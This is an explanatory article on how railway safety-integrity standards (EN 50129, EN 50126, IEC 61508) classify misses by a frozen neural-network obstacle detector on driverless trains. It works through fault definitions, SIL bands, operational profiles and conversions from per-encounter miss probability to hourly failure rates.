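# Whether machine-learning errors count as random or systematic failures under railway integrity standards

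## How do railway standards sort failures and set safety integrity levels?

Railway engineers sort the failures of electronic safety equipment into two classes. Random failures come from hardware that degrades, and designers express them as a rate per hour. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or operation, and engineers guard against them with a rigorous development process. A safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), combines a limit on the failure rate with a required degree of rigour in development. Machine learning fits this scheme badly because a trained network can give a wrong answer even when no part has broken and no programmer has made an identifiable mistake. Its developers also expect some wrong answers and report them as a percentage.

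A driverless train might have a forward-facing camera and a computer running a neural network that classifies each image as either clear track or an obstacle. The train brakes when the network detects an obstacle. Developers trained the network on pictures of railway track and then froze it, so its behaviour no longer changes in service. Such software is a learned component. Its misclassifications can be misses or false alarms. A miss is dangerous because the train keeps going when, for example, a person is standing on the line. If the network classifies a shadow across the sleepers as an obstacle, the result is a false alarm, which is a nuisance because the train brakes unnecessarily.

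Only missed detections count towards a safety target. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guidance note for the international railway industry, confines safety analysis to failures that lead to a hazard, and which failures those are depends on the application. False alarms still carry some indirect risk, because when equipment stops the trains, staff usually get them moving again under operating rules, which protect less well than the equipment does.

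### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though everyday speech does not. A fault is an abnormal state in the equipment, such as a memory cell that always reads zero. An error is a difference between the value the equipment computes and the correct one. A failure is the event in which the equipment stops being able to do what its users require. In the obstacle detector, a dead memory cell (fault) might corrupt the computed distance to a fallen tree (error), and the train then fails to brake in time (failure). Many faults never cause a failure, because nothing uses the bad cell or a later calculation discards the bad value. These definitions follow the November 2024 draft of *EN 50129:2026* (2026), a standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. The draft's exact wording matters when the supposed fault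 is a network that works just as its developers built it.

A typical random failure is a chip that leaves the factory sound, ages under heat and vibration, and eventually stops working. Nobody can predict when a given chip will fail, but the average number of failures per hour across thousands of identical chips is stable enough to measure and use in design calculations. Replacing the failed chip with a new one of the same type fully restores the detector.

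A software bug is a typical cause of systematic failure. Suppose a programmer wants the detector to ignore bridges and writes a line of code that discards any object wider than the track. The detector will then miss a lorry stuck sideways across a level crossing. This will happen on every train with that software release, even if the computer is replaced, because the new one will run the same program. Only changing the code fixes the problem. Abbott Risk Consulting similarly describes systematic failures as ones in which nothing breaks or wears out, and which repeat whenever the same conditions recur.

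On that account, all software failures are systematic, but hardware and people also produce systematic failures. Abbott Risk Consulting's examples include equipment that overheats or shakes apart because its specification was inadequate, and a valve that maintainers repeatedly leave in the wrong position in similar circumstances. It uses the maintenance example to show that designers do not control all systematic failures.

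Abbott Risk Consulting treats a human driver's mistakes as a mixture of random and systematic errors, and holds that nobody can assure a driver to any SIL, even where the measured error rate falls within the range for one. So when a detector takes over the driver's task of watching the line, there is no existing SIL to carry over, and someone has to work one out for the detector.

### Four standards and who uses them

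The railway standards derive from IEC 61508, the general international standard for programmable electronic systems in safety roles. In the arrangement typical of IEC 61508, a separate protective system monitors the main equipment, such as a chemical reactor, and shuts it down when it leaves its safe range. Railways seldom separate the two. Abbott Risk Consulting points out that the same railway system often handles both control and protection, and that one system commonly carries out several safety functions. The railway sector therefore has its own standards, and a supplier who complies with them need not also demonstrate compliance with IEC 61508.

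EN 50126 covers the whole railway system and the allocation of safety requirements within it. Under its second part, *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), the railway duty holder (the infrastructure manager or train operator with overall accountability) assesses the risk, treating the equipment as a black box and considering only what could go wrong at its boundary. The supplier then looks for the causes of each hazard inside the equipment and shows that the design controls them. For the obstacle detector, the duty holder would decide how often a train may continue towards an obstacle, given the fences, speeds and traffic on the line, and the supplier would find out how the lens, the computer or the program could let that happen. If the supplier's analysis finds a new hazard, the duty holder has to revise the risk assessment. *EN 50126-2:2017* also restricts SILs to electronic functions, so a trackside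 fence cannot have one.

EN 50129 sets requirements for electronic signalling systems, covering both the complete system and its hardware. It also governs the safety case, the documented demonstration that a product meets its safety requirements. A detector mounted on a train is at the edge of the standard's scope. Abbott Risk Consulting sees no fundamental objection to using the signalling standards' approach more widely on the railway, provided it does not add cost without a safety benefit.

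Software has its own standard, EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. It describes how to specify, write and test code for a given SIL. Guidance from before 2023, including the note by Abbott Risk Consulting, refers to EN 50128.

Outside Europe, the same material appears under other standard numbers. The International Electrotechnical Commission derived its IEC 62278 series from EN 50126 and published the second part only in July 2025 (IEC, 2025).

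A new edition of EN 50129 appeared in May 2026, and the British version, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), is dated 31 May. The 2018 edition stays in force in Slovakia until 31 May 2029, according to ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026). Estonia withdrew the 2018 edition on 2 June 2026, but equipment built to it is still presumed to conform with European rail law until an amendment appears in the Official Journal, according to the catalogue of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2018). A supplier in late 2026 may therefore meet either edition. The significant technical changes listed in the 2024 draft cover the reuse of existing systems, software tools, cybersecurity, qualification tests, basic integrity and insulation, but not learned components.

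### From a tolerable rate to a level

The calculation starts from a hazard and its tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest rate at which the railway can accept that hazard. Several unsafe failures may each lead to the hazard, so the designer divides the THR among them. Each share is a tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), the highest rate of unsafe failures per hour that the railway will accept for one function.

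Suppose, for example, that the operator accepts a train running on towards an obstacle without braking once in ten million hours, a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour. This happens if the detector does not report the obstacle or the braking command does not get through, so the rates of the two failures add up. If the designer splits the allowance evenly, each function has a TFFR of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the band containing that figure determines the detector's SIL.

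| TFFR per hour | Level | Mean time between unsafe failures, for one unit that never stops running |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ ≤ TFFR < 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 10⁻⁸ ≤ TFFR < 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 10⁻⁷ ≤ TFFR < 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁶ ≤ TFFR < 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | about 11 to 114 years |
| 10⁻⁵ ≤ TFFR | Basic integrity | about 11 years or less |

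The detector in the example falls in SIL 3 because splitting a target makes each share stricter. The hazard rate from which the detector's target was derived would itself fall in the SIL 2 band.

Basic integrity is the grade for functions that have some bearing on safety but do not need even SIL 1. The last row follows the 2024 draft, which closed a small gap in the 2018 edition, issued in Slovenia by SIST (2019). In the 2018 edition, basic integrity covered only rates above 10⁻⁵ per hour and SIL 1 covered only rates below it, so a function with a TFFR of exactly 10⁻⁵ had no grade.

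Abbott Risk Consulting says an engineer may use the table to look up the SIL for a tolerable failure rate, but warns against starting from a SIL and reading off a failure rate as though the equipment had achieved it. If a customer has set the SIL by judgement rather than calculation, the supplier should demonstrate the strictest rate in the band, which for SIL 2 is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The table also has no column for failures per demand. IEC 61508 has one, for protective systems that act only rarely, like a car's airbag. The railway standards dropped it, and Abbott Risk Consulting reports three reasons: leaving it out reduces ambiguity, any on-demand system can be modelled as a continuous one, and most modern signalling runs continuously anyway. This makes the table awkward to use for the obstacle detector, because a network's test results are given as misses per obstacle and the table lists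 only failures per hour.

### Why a level has two halves

A SIL requires both a limit on the failure rate and rigour in development, because neither is enough by itself. A supplier could build the detector from very reliable components, show by calculation that the hardware will almost never fail, and still deliver a product that fails to detect lorries on level crossings. Rigorous development can't prevent every failure either, since even a flawless program stops working when its processor burns out. The table in the international version of EN 50126-2 reflects both requirements in its IEC title, "SIL quantitative and qualitative measures".

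Abbott Risk Consulting describes how a supplier demonstrates integrity against random and systematic failures in a train door interlock, which keeps a train from drawing power while its doors are open. The door controller needs SIL 4. For random failures, which here means hardware failures, the supplier shows a rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per operating hour using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous outcome back to combinations of component failures. The controller's systematic failures are all failures of its embedded software. Instead of calculating a rate for these, the supplier selects techniques from the software standard that suit SIL 4 and gives evidence that competent and experienced people applied them.

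The techniques are mostly familiar good practice. Even SIL 1 calls for a quality system, a documented and repeatable development process, thorough verification and validation, records of decisions and an independent assessment. Higher levels add rigour. Tables in the standards grade each technique for each level as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, and a supplier must justify omitting a highly recommended technique.

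These tables separate the levels less finely than the rates do. Abbott Risk Consulting notes that SIL 1 and SIL 2 can share the same set of techniques, as can SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the rates for neighbouring levels differ by a factor of ten. When the techniques are the same, a SIL 4 program can differ from a SIL 3 program only in how thoroughly the developers applied them and how thoroughly others checked the result. Under the guidance, suppliers should therefore set criteria for judging that thoroughness.

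A SIL therefore describes the engineering effort behind a function, not the safety achieved. Abbott Risk Consulting accepts that a SIL 2 system may perform as well as one would expect of SIL 4, and that a SIL 4 system may perform only as well as one would expect of SIL 2. Calling a device "a SIL 3 camera" overstates what has been shown. It is more careful to say that the function needed a given SIL, that the developers followed the processes for it, and that an independent assessor agreed.

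### Why the process half carries no number

According to Abbott Risk Consulting, EN 50128 has no method for estimating the probability of software failure because "there is no random element in software". The program with the lorry bug, for example, fails every time for a lorry and never for a cow, rather than at random one time in a million.

That reason is incomplete, because lorries get stuck on crossings at some average frequency, and the guidance itself allows a direct claim about how often software fails dangerously. To make that claim, the supplier needs thorough failure records, a substantially unchanged program, a known total of operating hours, and future use that resembles past use. For relatively simple systems, random testing that resembles real use can serve instead.

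The practical reason is stronger. Nobody can collect enough operating hours to demonstrate the failure rates that matter. Under the rule of thumb in Abbott Risk Consulting's guidance, a supplier who has seen no dangerous failures may claim a mean time between failures of at most one third of the hours on record. To claim one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, a fleet of 100 trains would have to run day and night for nearly three and a half years without a dangerous failure. The boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 is a hundred times stricter and would take the same fleet about 340 years. The guidance concludes that claims better than SIL 2 are difficult to make from service or test data, and that even SIL 2 can be a struggle. The standards rely on process rigour instead because an assessor can inspect it before the trains run.

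### The assumption underneath

If a SIL sets a number for random failures but not for systematic ones, the figure in the safety case covers only random failures. That figure can represent the safety of the whole function only if the development measures have made systematic failures rare enough to ignore, which the method assumes.

Abbott Risk Consulting is more cautious. Its guidance allows an analyst to set the probability of software failure to zero in a fault tree, but only to exclude software from the calculation, not to claim that it never fails. The supplier should present the result with an explanation and the SIL of the function. Abbott does expect a supplier who has followed the measures for a SIL to achieve a systematic failure rate within the band for that SIL.

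A software failure rate within the SIL 4 band can still be too high to leave out of the calculation. If the door controller's hardware has a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour and its software is near the lenient end of the band, close to 10⁻⁸, the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. That total falls in SIL 3, and the omitted software accounts for ten elevenths of it. Even at the strict end of the band, the software would double the published hardware-only figure. Omitting the software is harmless only if good process achieves a rate considerably better than the band requires. Some railway projects have instead included the software at the worst rate in the band. Abbott Risk Consulting finds no support for this in the standard but does not think it unreasonable, as long as test results support the figure.

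Assuming that software has zero probability of failure can hide serious risks when the software performs a protective function. In a fault tree for the driverless train, a collision requires an obstacle on the line and a detector that does not report it, so the analyst multiplies the two probabilities. If the probability that the detector's software fails is zero, the product is also zero, and the analysis leaves out collisions due to misses, however many obstacles there are. Abbott Risk Consulting warns of this problem and suggests reporting probabilities for points lower in the tree, or dividing the allowed failures equally between hardware and software, though it admits that this split is arbitrary.

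Conventional software allows at least a rough check on the assumption. Abbott Risk Consulting expects a program that has met its integrity requirements to show very few errors, if any, in system testing, so many errors at that stage are a sign that the development process went wrong. But the obstacle detector's network can miss a measurable share of the obstacles in its final test even when its development went entirely to plan.

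## What do the standards' own definitions make of a misclassification?

Suppose a driverless train approaches a person crouching between the rails at dusk. The camera takes a sharp picture and the computer calculates everything correctly, but the network classifies the picture as clear track, and the train does not brake. IEC 61508 and the railway standards define "random" differently, so whether this error counts as random or systematic can depend on which standard an assessor applies.

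### What counts as random

Schäbe's *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (September 2025) sets out the IEC 61508 definition of a random hardware failure, which must occur at a random time and result from the degradation of hardware. The miss meets the first condition, since nobody could have predicted when a train would meet this person. It does not meet the second, because nothing in the camera or the computer had degraded, so the miss is not a random hardware failure under IEC 61508.

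The IEC's free online dictionary, Electropedia, also gives the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure (*systematic failure*, 2014). Such a failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and people can eliminate it only by modifying the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. The definition sets no condition on timing, so a systematic failure may also happen at an unpredictable moment. Schäbe gives the example of equipment that cannot withstand a temperature within its own specification. It works until the first night that is cold enough, and nobody can predict which night that will be. Schäbe writes only about hardware, but the crouching person triggers a misclassification in the same way that the cold night triggers the equipment failure. IEC 61508 therefore has to distinguish random from systematic failures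 by the degradation condition, since unpredictable timing can't separate them.

In the 2024 draft of the railway standard EN 50129, CENELEC defines a random fault as the "unpredictable occurrence of a fault", without mentioning hardware, wear or ageing. A supplier who wanted to count misses as random could cite this definition and argue that nobody can predict a miss.

The definition concerns the occurrence of the fault, not of its effects, which weakens the argument. Whatever weakness made the frozen network overlook the person had been in every copy on every train since training ended, and only the person's arrival was unpredictable. The supplier might reply that the weakness itself arose unpredictably, since no developer knows beforehand which pictures a network will get wrong after training. That is true, but programmers don't foresee their own bugs either. On this reading, nearly every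 bug would be a random fault and the systematic class would be almost empty, yet the draft has an annex of techniques for avoiding systematic faults.

The title of that annex also suggests that the drafters saw random faults as physical events that designers can contain but not prevent, since it refers to avoiding systematic faults but controlling both random and systematic ones. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the signalling standard IEC 62425 and the international counterpart of EN 50129, has the same annex title. Its tables of component failure modes cover only physical parts, from resistors and capacitors to batteries and simple sensors.

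An assessor therefore has good grounds for reading "random" narrowly in the railway standards too, and CENELEC describes the draft as in line with the EN 61508 series. But this reading is an inference from context, because the railway draft, unlike IEC 61508, does not explicitly rule out a random classification. The assessor also cannot simply import the stricter definition, since the railway standards are sufficient without IEC 61508.

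The IEC's general dependability vocabulary is also looser than IEC 61508 about what counts as systematic. Its Electropedia entry for *systematic fault* (2015) covers any fault that appears whenever particular conditions of use arise, and does not require that only a design change can remove it.

### Four tests for one miss

These definitions suggest four questions an investigator could ask about the miss. The table compares the answers with those for a dead memory cell and for the bug that made a detector ignore lorries.

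| Question | Dead memory cell | Lorry bug | Missed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same input repeat the error? | Yes, but only on that train | Yes, on every train | Yes for the same picture, on every train |
| Has anything degraded? | Yes | No | No |
| Would only a change to the design or process remove it? | No, a new part does | Yes, new code | Yes, new data, training or sensors |
| Can anyone name the cause? | Yes | Yes, a line of code | Only in part |

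Repetition alone proves little. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), a separate entry from the one taken from IEC 61508, defines the term as a failure that consistently occurs under particular conditions. A note adds that people can reproduce a systematic failure by applying the same conditions, "although not all reproducible failures are systematic". The dead memory cell is a case in point, since it can spoil the same calculation every time. An investigator should therefore replay the recorded picture on another train's computer. The network will miss the person there too, because both trains run the same software. (A borderline result might change if the processors add up numbers in a different order and round them differently.)

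It is less clear what counts as the same conditions. The next train's camera would capture the person from a slightly different angle and in slightly different light, and its network might well detect an obstacle. An engineer can describe the condition for the lorry bug as any object wider than the track. For the network, the only condition known to produce the miss may be that exact picture. This seems very narrow for a "condition of use", but the reliability literature does allow it, because a picture is input data. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reprints a 2013 ISO technical report on safety systems, treats software bugs as faults already present in the system, which cause failures when the input data activate them.

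Degradation is easy to rule out as the cause of a misclassification when the camera and computer are sound, because an investigator can confirm that the stored network still matches the released version bit for bit.

The third question also points towards a systematic failure. As with the lorry bug, a new computer won't remove the miss. IADC Lexicon's *Systemic Failure*, from the same ISO report, notes that repair without modification will usually leave the cause of a systematic failure in place. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the general railway reliability and safety standard numbered IEC 62278-1, notes that corrective maintenance of software always involves some modification. The IEC 61508 definition covers both design and manufacture, so it applies whichever of the two training a network counts as.

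Retraining is a messier repair than correcting a line of code, though, because it can change all the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). The new version may detect the crouching person but miss someone the old version detected. Training also can't fix every miss. If a person in a dark coat and a heap of ballast produce identical pictures, no network can tell them apart from the picture alone, and the designer has to add another sensor, such as a thermal camera, which is still a change to the design. The definition requires only that a modification would eliminate this failure, even if it also affects how the system handles other cases.

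Naming the cause is the hardest of the four. Suppose the developers find that their training pictures include very few crouching people at dusk. They add 500, retrain the network, and the miss disappears. But training usually starts from random weights, and the miss might also disappear if they retrained on the old pictures from a different random start. In that case, the gap in the data, which looked like the cause, did not determine the miss on its own. The only cause the developers can name with certainty is the full set of weights that the original training produced, which explains little.

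Whether this matters depends on what "a certain cause" means. Schäbe takes a systematic failure to be deterministic in that someone can point to one well-defined cause, and the network's miss fits that reading poorly. The railway vocabulary suggests a broader reading. Electropedia's entry for *systematic failure integrity* (2017), which the IEC took from the 2007 edition of IEC 62425, defines it as how free a system is from "unidentified hazardous errors and the causes thereof". If that integrity concerns errors nobody has identified, it would be odd to require a named cause before classing a failure as systematic.

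Read literally, that wording doesn't count identified hazardous errors against systematic failure integrity. Programmers normally correct a hazardous bug once they find it, so the hazardous errors left in a released program are mostly unidentified. But a network's developers may release it with a list of the test pictures in which it missed an obstacle, and none of those errors would count. The drafters can hardly have intended this in 2007, and an assessor should not accept an argument based on it.

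The list of typical causes in one machinery-safety standard fits a gap in the training data better. The list, as given in the Czech standards catalogue entry *systematická porucha* (nlfnorm.cz), includes human error in specifying safety requirements and designing software, and inadequately specified environmental conditions. A developer who never specified that the network must cope with crouching people at dusk has made a mistake of that kind. If the developer did specify it and supplied plenty of pictures, a remaining miss is harder to blame on anyone. Even then, an obscure cause doesn't make the failure random, because the same weights still produce the same answer for the same picture.

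### When hardware corrupts the network's output

A network can also miss an obstacle because of a hardware fault. Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and a failing memory cell or radiation can flip one of them. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, which will almost never matter. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes the weight to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may make the network's output nonsense.

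If a worn-out memory cell or a particle strike changes a stored value and the train fails to brake as a result, the failure is random. The worn-out cell meets both conditions in IEC 61508, because it fails at a random time and through hardware degradation. A particle strike meets the railway definition exactly, because the fault occurs unpredictably while the train is in service. Strictly speaking, it doesn't meet the degradation condition in IEC 61508, since it wears nothing out and rewriting the memory restores the right value. Engineers still treat such upsets as random hardware failures, because the cause is physical and no correction to the program would prevent it.

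This failure looks like a misclassification from the outside, because in both cases a person was on the track and the detector reported none. An investigator can tell the two apart by replaying the recorded image on a fault-free computer with a verified copy of the network. If the copy detects the person, the investigator should suspect the hardware on the train. If the copy also misses the person, the problem lies in what the network learned. Suppliers need this distinction in their failure records because they already have established methods for hardware faults. IEC 62425, for instance, has a table of measures for detecting faults in integrated circuits by testing them periodically while they run.

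A misclassification can involve both a random and a systematic fault. Suppose six of a camera's pixels have died and the network misses a person as a result. The dead pixels are a random fault. But if the specification required the detector to work with up to ten dead pixels, the design is also at fault, much like Schäbe's equipment that fails at a temperature it should withstand. The supplier then has to record both a random fault in the camera and a systematic fault in the network.

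### Is a tolerated miss a fault at all?

The analysis so far has assumed that the misclassification of the crouching person revealed a fault in the network. The draft of EN 50129 defines a fault as an "abnormal condition", and IEC kept that phrase in IEC 62278-1 in 2025. A network that behaves as its developers expected may not be in an abnormal condition.

Suppose the network is required to miss no more than 1% of people on the track. In the acceptance test, the developers show it 10,000 people and it misses 80, or 0.8%. The network passes, the assessor agrees, and the train enters service. The network then misses the person at dusk. It has still met its own requirement, and its weights have not changed since they were approved.

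The miss is still an error under the draft, which defines an error by comparing the computed value with the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". The network computed a clear track when there was a person on it, whatever the specification tolerated. A supplier could have disputed this under the 2003 edition of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway applications*, which defined an error as a deviation from the intended design. A network within its 1% limit arguably does not deviate from the design. CENELEC had replaced that wording by the 2018 edition. However, an error does not prove a fault, because a note in the draft gives a faulty item as only one possible source of error.

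The miss is also a failure, at least of the complete function, because the railway required the detector to report a person in time for the train to brake. This holds even though the draft's term is "loss of ability" and the network never had the ability to recognise this picture. The program with the lorry bug never had the ability to detect lorries, and engineers still count that as a failure. A 1% allowance for the network does not change the result, because the duty holder's tolerable rate applies at the boundary of the equipment. A supplier therefore cannot remove misses from the count by tolerating them in the specification of one component.

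It is harder to decide whether a fault caused this failure. The allowance alone doesn't make the miss normal, because designers also allow for a certain rate of chip failures, and a chip that dies within that allowance is still called faulty. But a dead chip differs physically from a working one, whereas the network that missed the person is identical to the one that detected a fallen tree a minute earlier. The program with the lorry bug doesn't change either, but its code differs from what the programmer was supposed to write, and that mismatch is the fault. The network has no such mismatch if its requirement permits a 1% miss rate, so it isn't faulty in either of these ways.

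If the network instead misses 140 of the 10,000 people, it exceeds its limit, and the developers must correct a defective design. Nobody can say which 40 of the 140 misses are the excess. The network may miss the crouching person in both tests, but that miss is part of normal performance when the total is within the limit and evidence of a fault when it is not. On this reading, "fault" describes the network's overall record rather than its answer to any one picture.

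An assessor could avoid the word "abnormal" by using the general vocabulary. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines a fault as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state", which may result from a deficiency in the specification or design. The network's weights are an internal state, and they leave it unable to recognise this person. But whether this inability is a fault still depends on what is required. If the requirement is to detect every person, each miss reveals a fault, and a supplier is unlikely to be able to show that any trained network complies. If the requirement is to detect 99% of people, a single miss does not reveal a fault. The classification would then depend on the wording of the specification, which the supplier often helps to write. It is safer for the supplier to state the requirements for the network and for the complete function separately, and to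 record every miss as a failure of the function.

The railway draft divides faults into random and systematic. If an assessor finds a fault in the network, it is better read as systematic, because nothing has degraded and only a modification will remove it. If the assessor finds no fault, the function has still failed, but there is no fault to classify. The failure therefore falls outside both classes, which is one reason some engineers want a third. IEC 61508 avoids this difficulty because it classifies failures directly. Under that standard, a failure that only retraining or redesign can remove is systematic, even if nobody made a mistake in the training. Neither standard's definition of "random" refers to measurement, so misses are not random just because developers express them as a percentage.

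## How can a fixed network have a failure rate?

A frozen network always gives the same answer for the same picture. Whether it misses the next obstacle is a matter of chance only because nobody knows what that obstacle will be, or in what light the train will meet it. The network handles some of those situations correctly and others wrongly, so its miss rate depends on where and when the trains run, and can change while the network stays the same.

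### Failure regions and operational profiles

An encounter is one train's approach to a real obstacle. The camera takes a series of pictures during the approach, and an analyst can treat the series as a single input. For each possible input, the detector either reports the obstacle in time or misses it. The inputs that lead to a miss make up the detector's failure region.

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that trains meet in service. To find the miss probability, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the inputs in the failure region:

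miss probability = Σ (probability of meeting input x), summed over every x in the failure region

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the same construction for conventional programs. They define a function that equals 1 when a program's output for an input is correct and 0 when it is incorrect. The function is deterministic, which in their model is what makes software failures systematic. Probability enters only because the inputs arrive according to some distribution.

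A failure can be systematic and still have a probability. The definitions in IEC 61508, as Ladkin and Littlewood quote them, support this. Safety integrity is defined as a probability of performing satisfactorily, and software safety integrity is the part of it that relates to systematic failures.

The lorry bug has a miss probability too. If one encounter in 200 involves something wider than the track, the bug causes a miss in 0.5% of encounters. The miss probability depends on how often inputs in the failure region occur, so the number of such inputs doesn't matter by itself. A network may give wrong answers to many pictures that no railway camera will ever take without this raising its miss probability.

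The idea long predates neural networks on trains. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system, for instance, can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They describe a new program as containing a finite number of faults, each causing failures at its own rate. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

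Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 of the same units. Developers who retrain a network on its own misses will probably see a similar slowdown, because they will find the common kinds of miss first.

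### The low-sun example

Suppose the detector misses 0.2% of obstacles in ordinary light but 80% when the sun is low and shines into the lens. On the first line where it is used, 1% of encounters happen in low sun. The operator then moves the trains to a line that runs east to west, where 5% of encounters happen in low sun.

| Condition | Miss probability | Share of encounters, first line | Contribution | Share of encounters, second line | Contribution |
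|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 0.2% | 99% | 0.198% | 95% | 0.19% |
| Low sun | 80% | 1% | 0.8% | 5% | 4.0% |
| All encounters | | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 4.2% |

The detector now misses four times as many obstacles, although the network's weights have not changed. On a metro line that runs entirely in tunnels, it might miss only 0.2% of obstacles.

The mix of conditions also affects test results. Developers will want plenty of low-sun cases in the test because the detector is weak in low sun. If half of the test encounters are in low sun, the detector will miss 40.1% of all test encounters, a rate that doesn't apply to any real railway. The developers have to measure the miss probability separately for each condition and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service.

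Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, suggest a similar treatment. They compare a learned classifier's operating context to the temperature of hardware, whose failure probability varies with temperature. The comparison is helpful, but the relevant conditions are harder to identify for a network. Engineers know in advance that temperature matters to a chip, while a network's developers may not know that low sun matters until they have seen it cause misses. Weighting by condition works only for the conditions that someone has thought to separate. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same difficulty in conventional software, where specific and non-obvious combinations of events cause failures and there is usually no single stress that an engineer can increase and measure.

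### Frames, encounters and hours

The railway table of safety integrity levels lists failures per hour, so the supplier has to convert the miss probability. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in every 2,000 operating hours. With 1% of encounters missed, the rate is

0.01 ÷ 2,000 hours = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or five dangerous misses per million hours. This figure lies in the SIL 1 band. On the line with more low sun, the rate is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The rate would also double if twice as many people trespassed on the line.

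A supplier who read the same 1% as an error rate per frame would calculate 360 errors per hour, because a camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. The two results differ by a factor of 72 million, the number of frames the camera takes between encounters.

The 360 is the wrong rate for dangerous misses because almost all of those frames show clear track, where an error is a false alarm. Only the few frames that show an obstacle can contribute to a miss. The table is based on an assumed 20 frames per encounter in which the detector could still report the obstacle in time.

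| What the 1% refers to | Occasions per hour | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame, with or without an obstacle | 36,000 | 360 |
| Frames that show an obstacle | 0.01 | 0.0001 missed frames |
| Encounters | 0.0005 | 0.000005 missed obstacles |

Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a household fuse, a single piece of wire with two functions. It conducts current continuously, and it breaks the circuit on the rare occasions when the current is too high. The obstacle detector likewise confirms clear track all day and reports an obstacle once in 2,000 hours. Test results for the continuous task provide little evidence of how well the detector performs the rare one, so a detector that is right on 99.99% of frames may still miss most obstacles.

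The best unit depends on when the danger arises. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a requirement per flight may make more sense than one per hour for flight-control computers, which are most likely to have a safety-related failure during take-off or landing. For the detector, the corresponding unit is the encounter. The supplier should therefore report both the miss probability per encounter and the assumed number of encounters per hour, because another railway will need to substitute its own encounter rate.

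IEC 61508 has a scale for failures per demand, but it wouldn't remove the need for this conversion. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an explanation by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, notes that this scale covers functions needed less than once a year. A train in continuous operation with one encounter every 2,000 hours would have more than four a year.

The average probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508 sounds like the miss probability, but it mainly concerns hardware that is already out of action when someone needs it, as *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains. A relay might break unnoticed in March and stay broken until a test in June, so testing every month would lower the average. Testing a frozen network every month does not change its miss probability.

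### Why successive frames are not independent trials

Suppose the detector misses 1% of the frames that show an obstacle, and a single detection is enough to stop the train. If 20 frames were independent chances to detect the obstacle, the probability of missing it in all of them would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is effectively zero.

The frames aren't independent, because a train at 90 km/h moves only 2.5 metres between frames. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat against the same background, so a network that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Ladkin and Littlewood list independence among the conditions for their calculation, meaning that the outcome of each trial must not depend on earlier ones.

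Low sun alone makes the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure far too low. Suppose the 0.2% and 80% miss rates from the earlier example apply to single frames, and the frames are independent except that all 20 share the same light. The detector still misses 1% of frames on average. But in low sun, which occurs in 1% of encounters, it misses all 20 with a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The overall miss probability is therefore about 0.00012 per encounter, or one in 8,700. If the frames also share everything else that affects detection, the detector misses either all 20 or none, and the miss probability per encounter is 1%.

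Real detectors will fall in between. Kaindl and Kramer note that a small change in the input sometimes changes a deep network's output a great deal, so a detector may miss a person in one frame and find the same person in the next. Developers have to test complete approaches to measure how much the extra frames help, because they can't work it out from the error rate on single frames.

Treating the whole approach as one trial avoids the problem. Ladkin and Littlewood allow this for software that returns to a known starting state between trials, even if it uses memory during a trial. Their example is a temperature alarm that stores recent readings to calculate how fast the temperature is rising. A detector that tracks an object from frame to frame, and clears its data on the object a few seconds after it has gone, would meet this condition. One that adapts its brightness settings over several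 days might not, because its response to an obstacle could depend on the weather on previous days.

Their calculation for continuous operation also assumes a constant failure rate, but the detector's hourly figure is an average over hours with very different rates. If obstacles are equally frequent in all light, the detector misses 10⁻⁶ per hour in ordinary light and 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour in low sun, 400 times as many. The average of 5 × 10⁻⁶ may fairly summarize a year's operation, but it would badly mislead an operator who used it to decide whether to run trains at sunrise.

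### What a failure-free record can prove

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 already gives guidance on making statistical claims about existing software from its operating record. The annex is informative, meaning it gives advice rather than requirements, and according to Kaindl and Kramer it covers only previous use of exactly the same software. They add that a supplier might use it to show that a program built for SIL 1 is also good enough for SIL 2.

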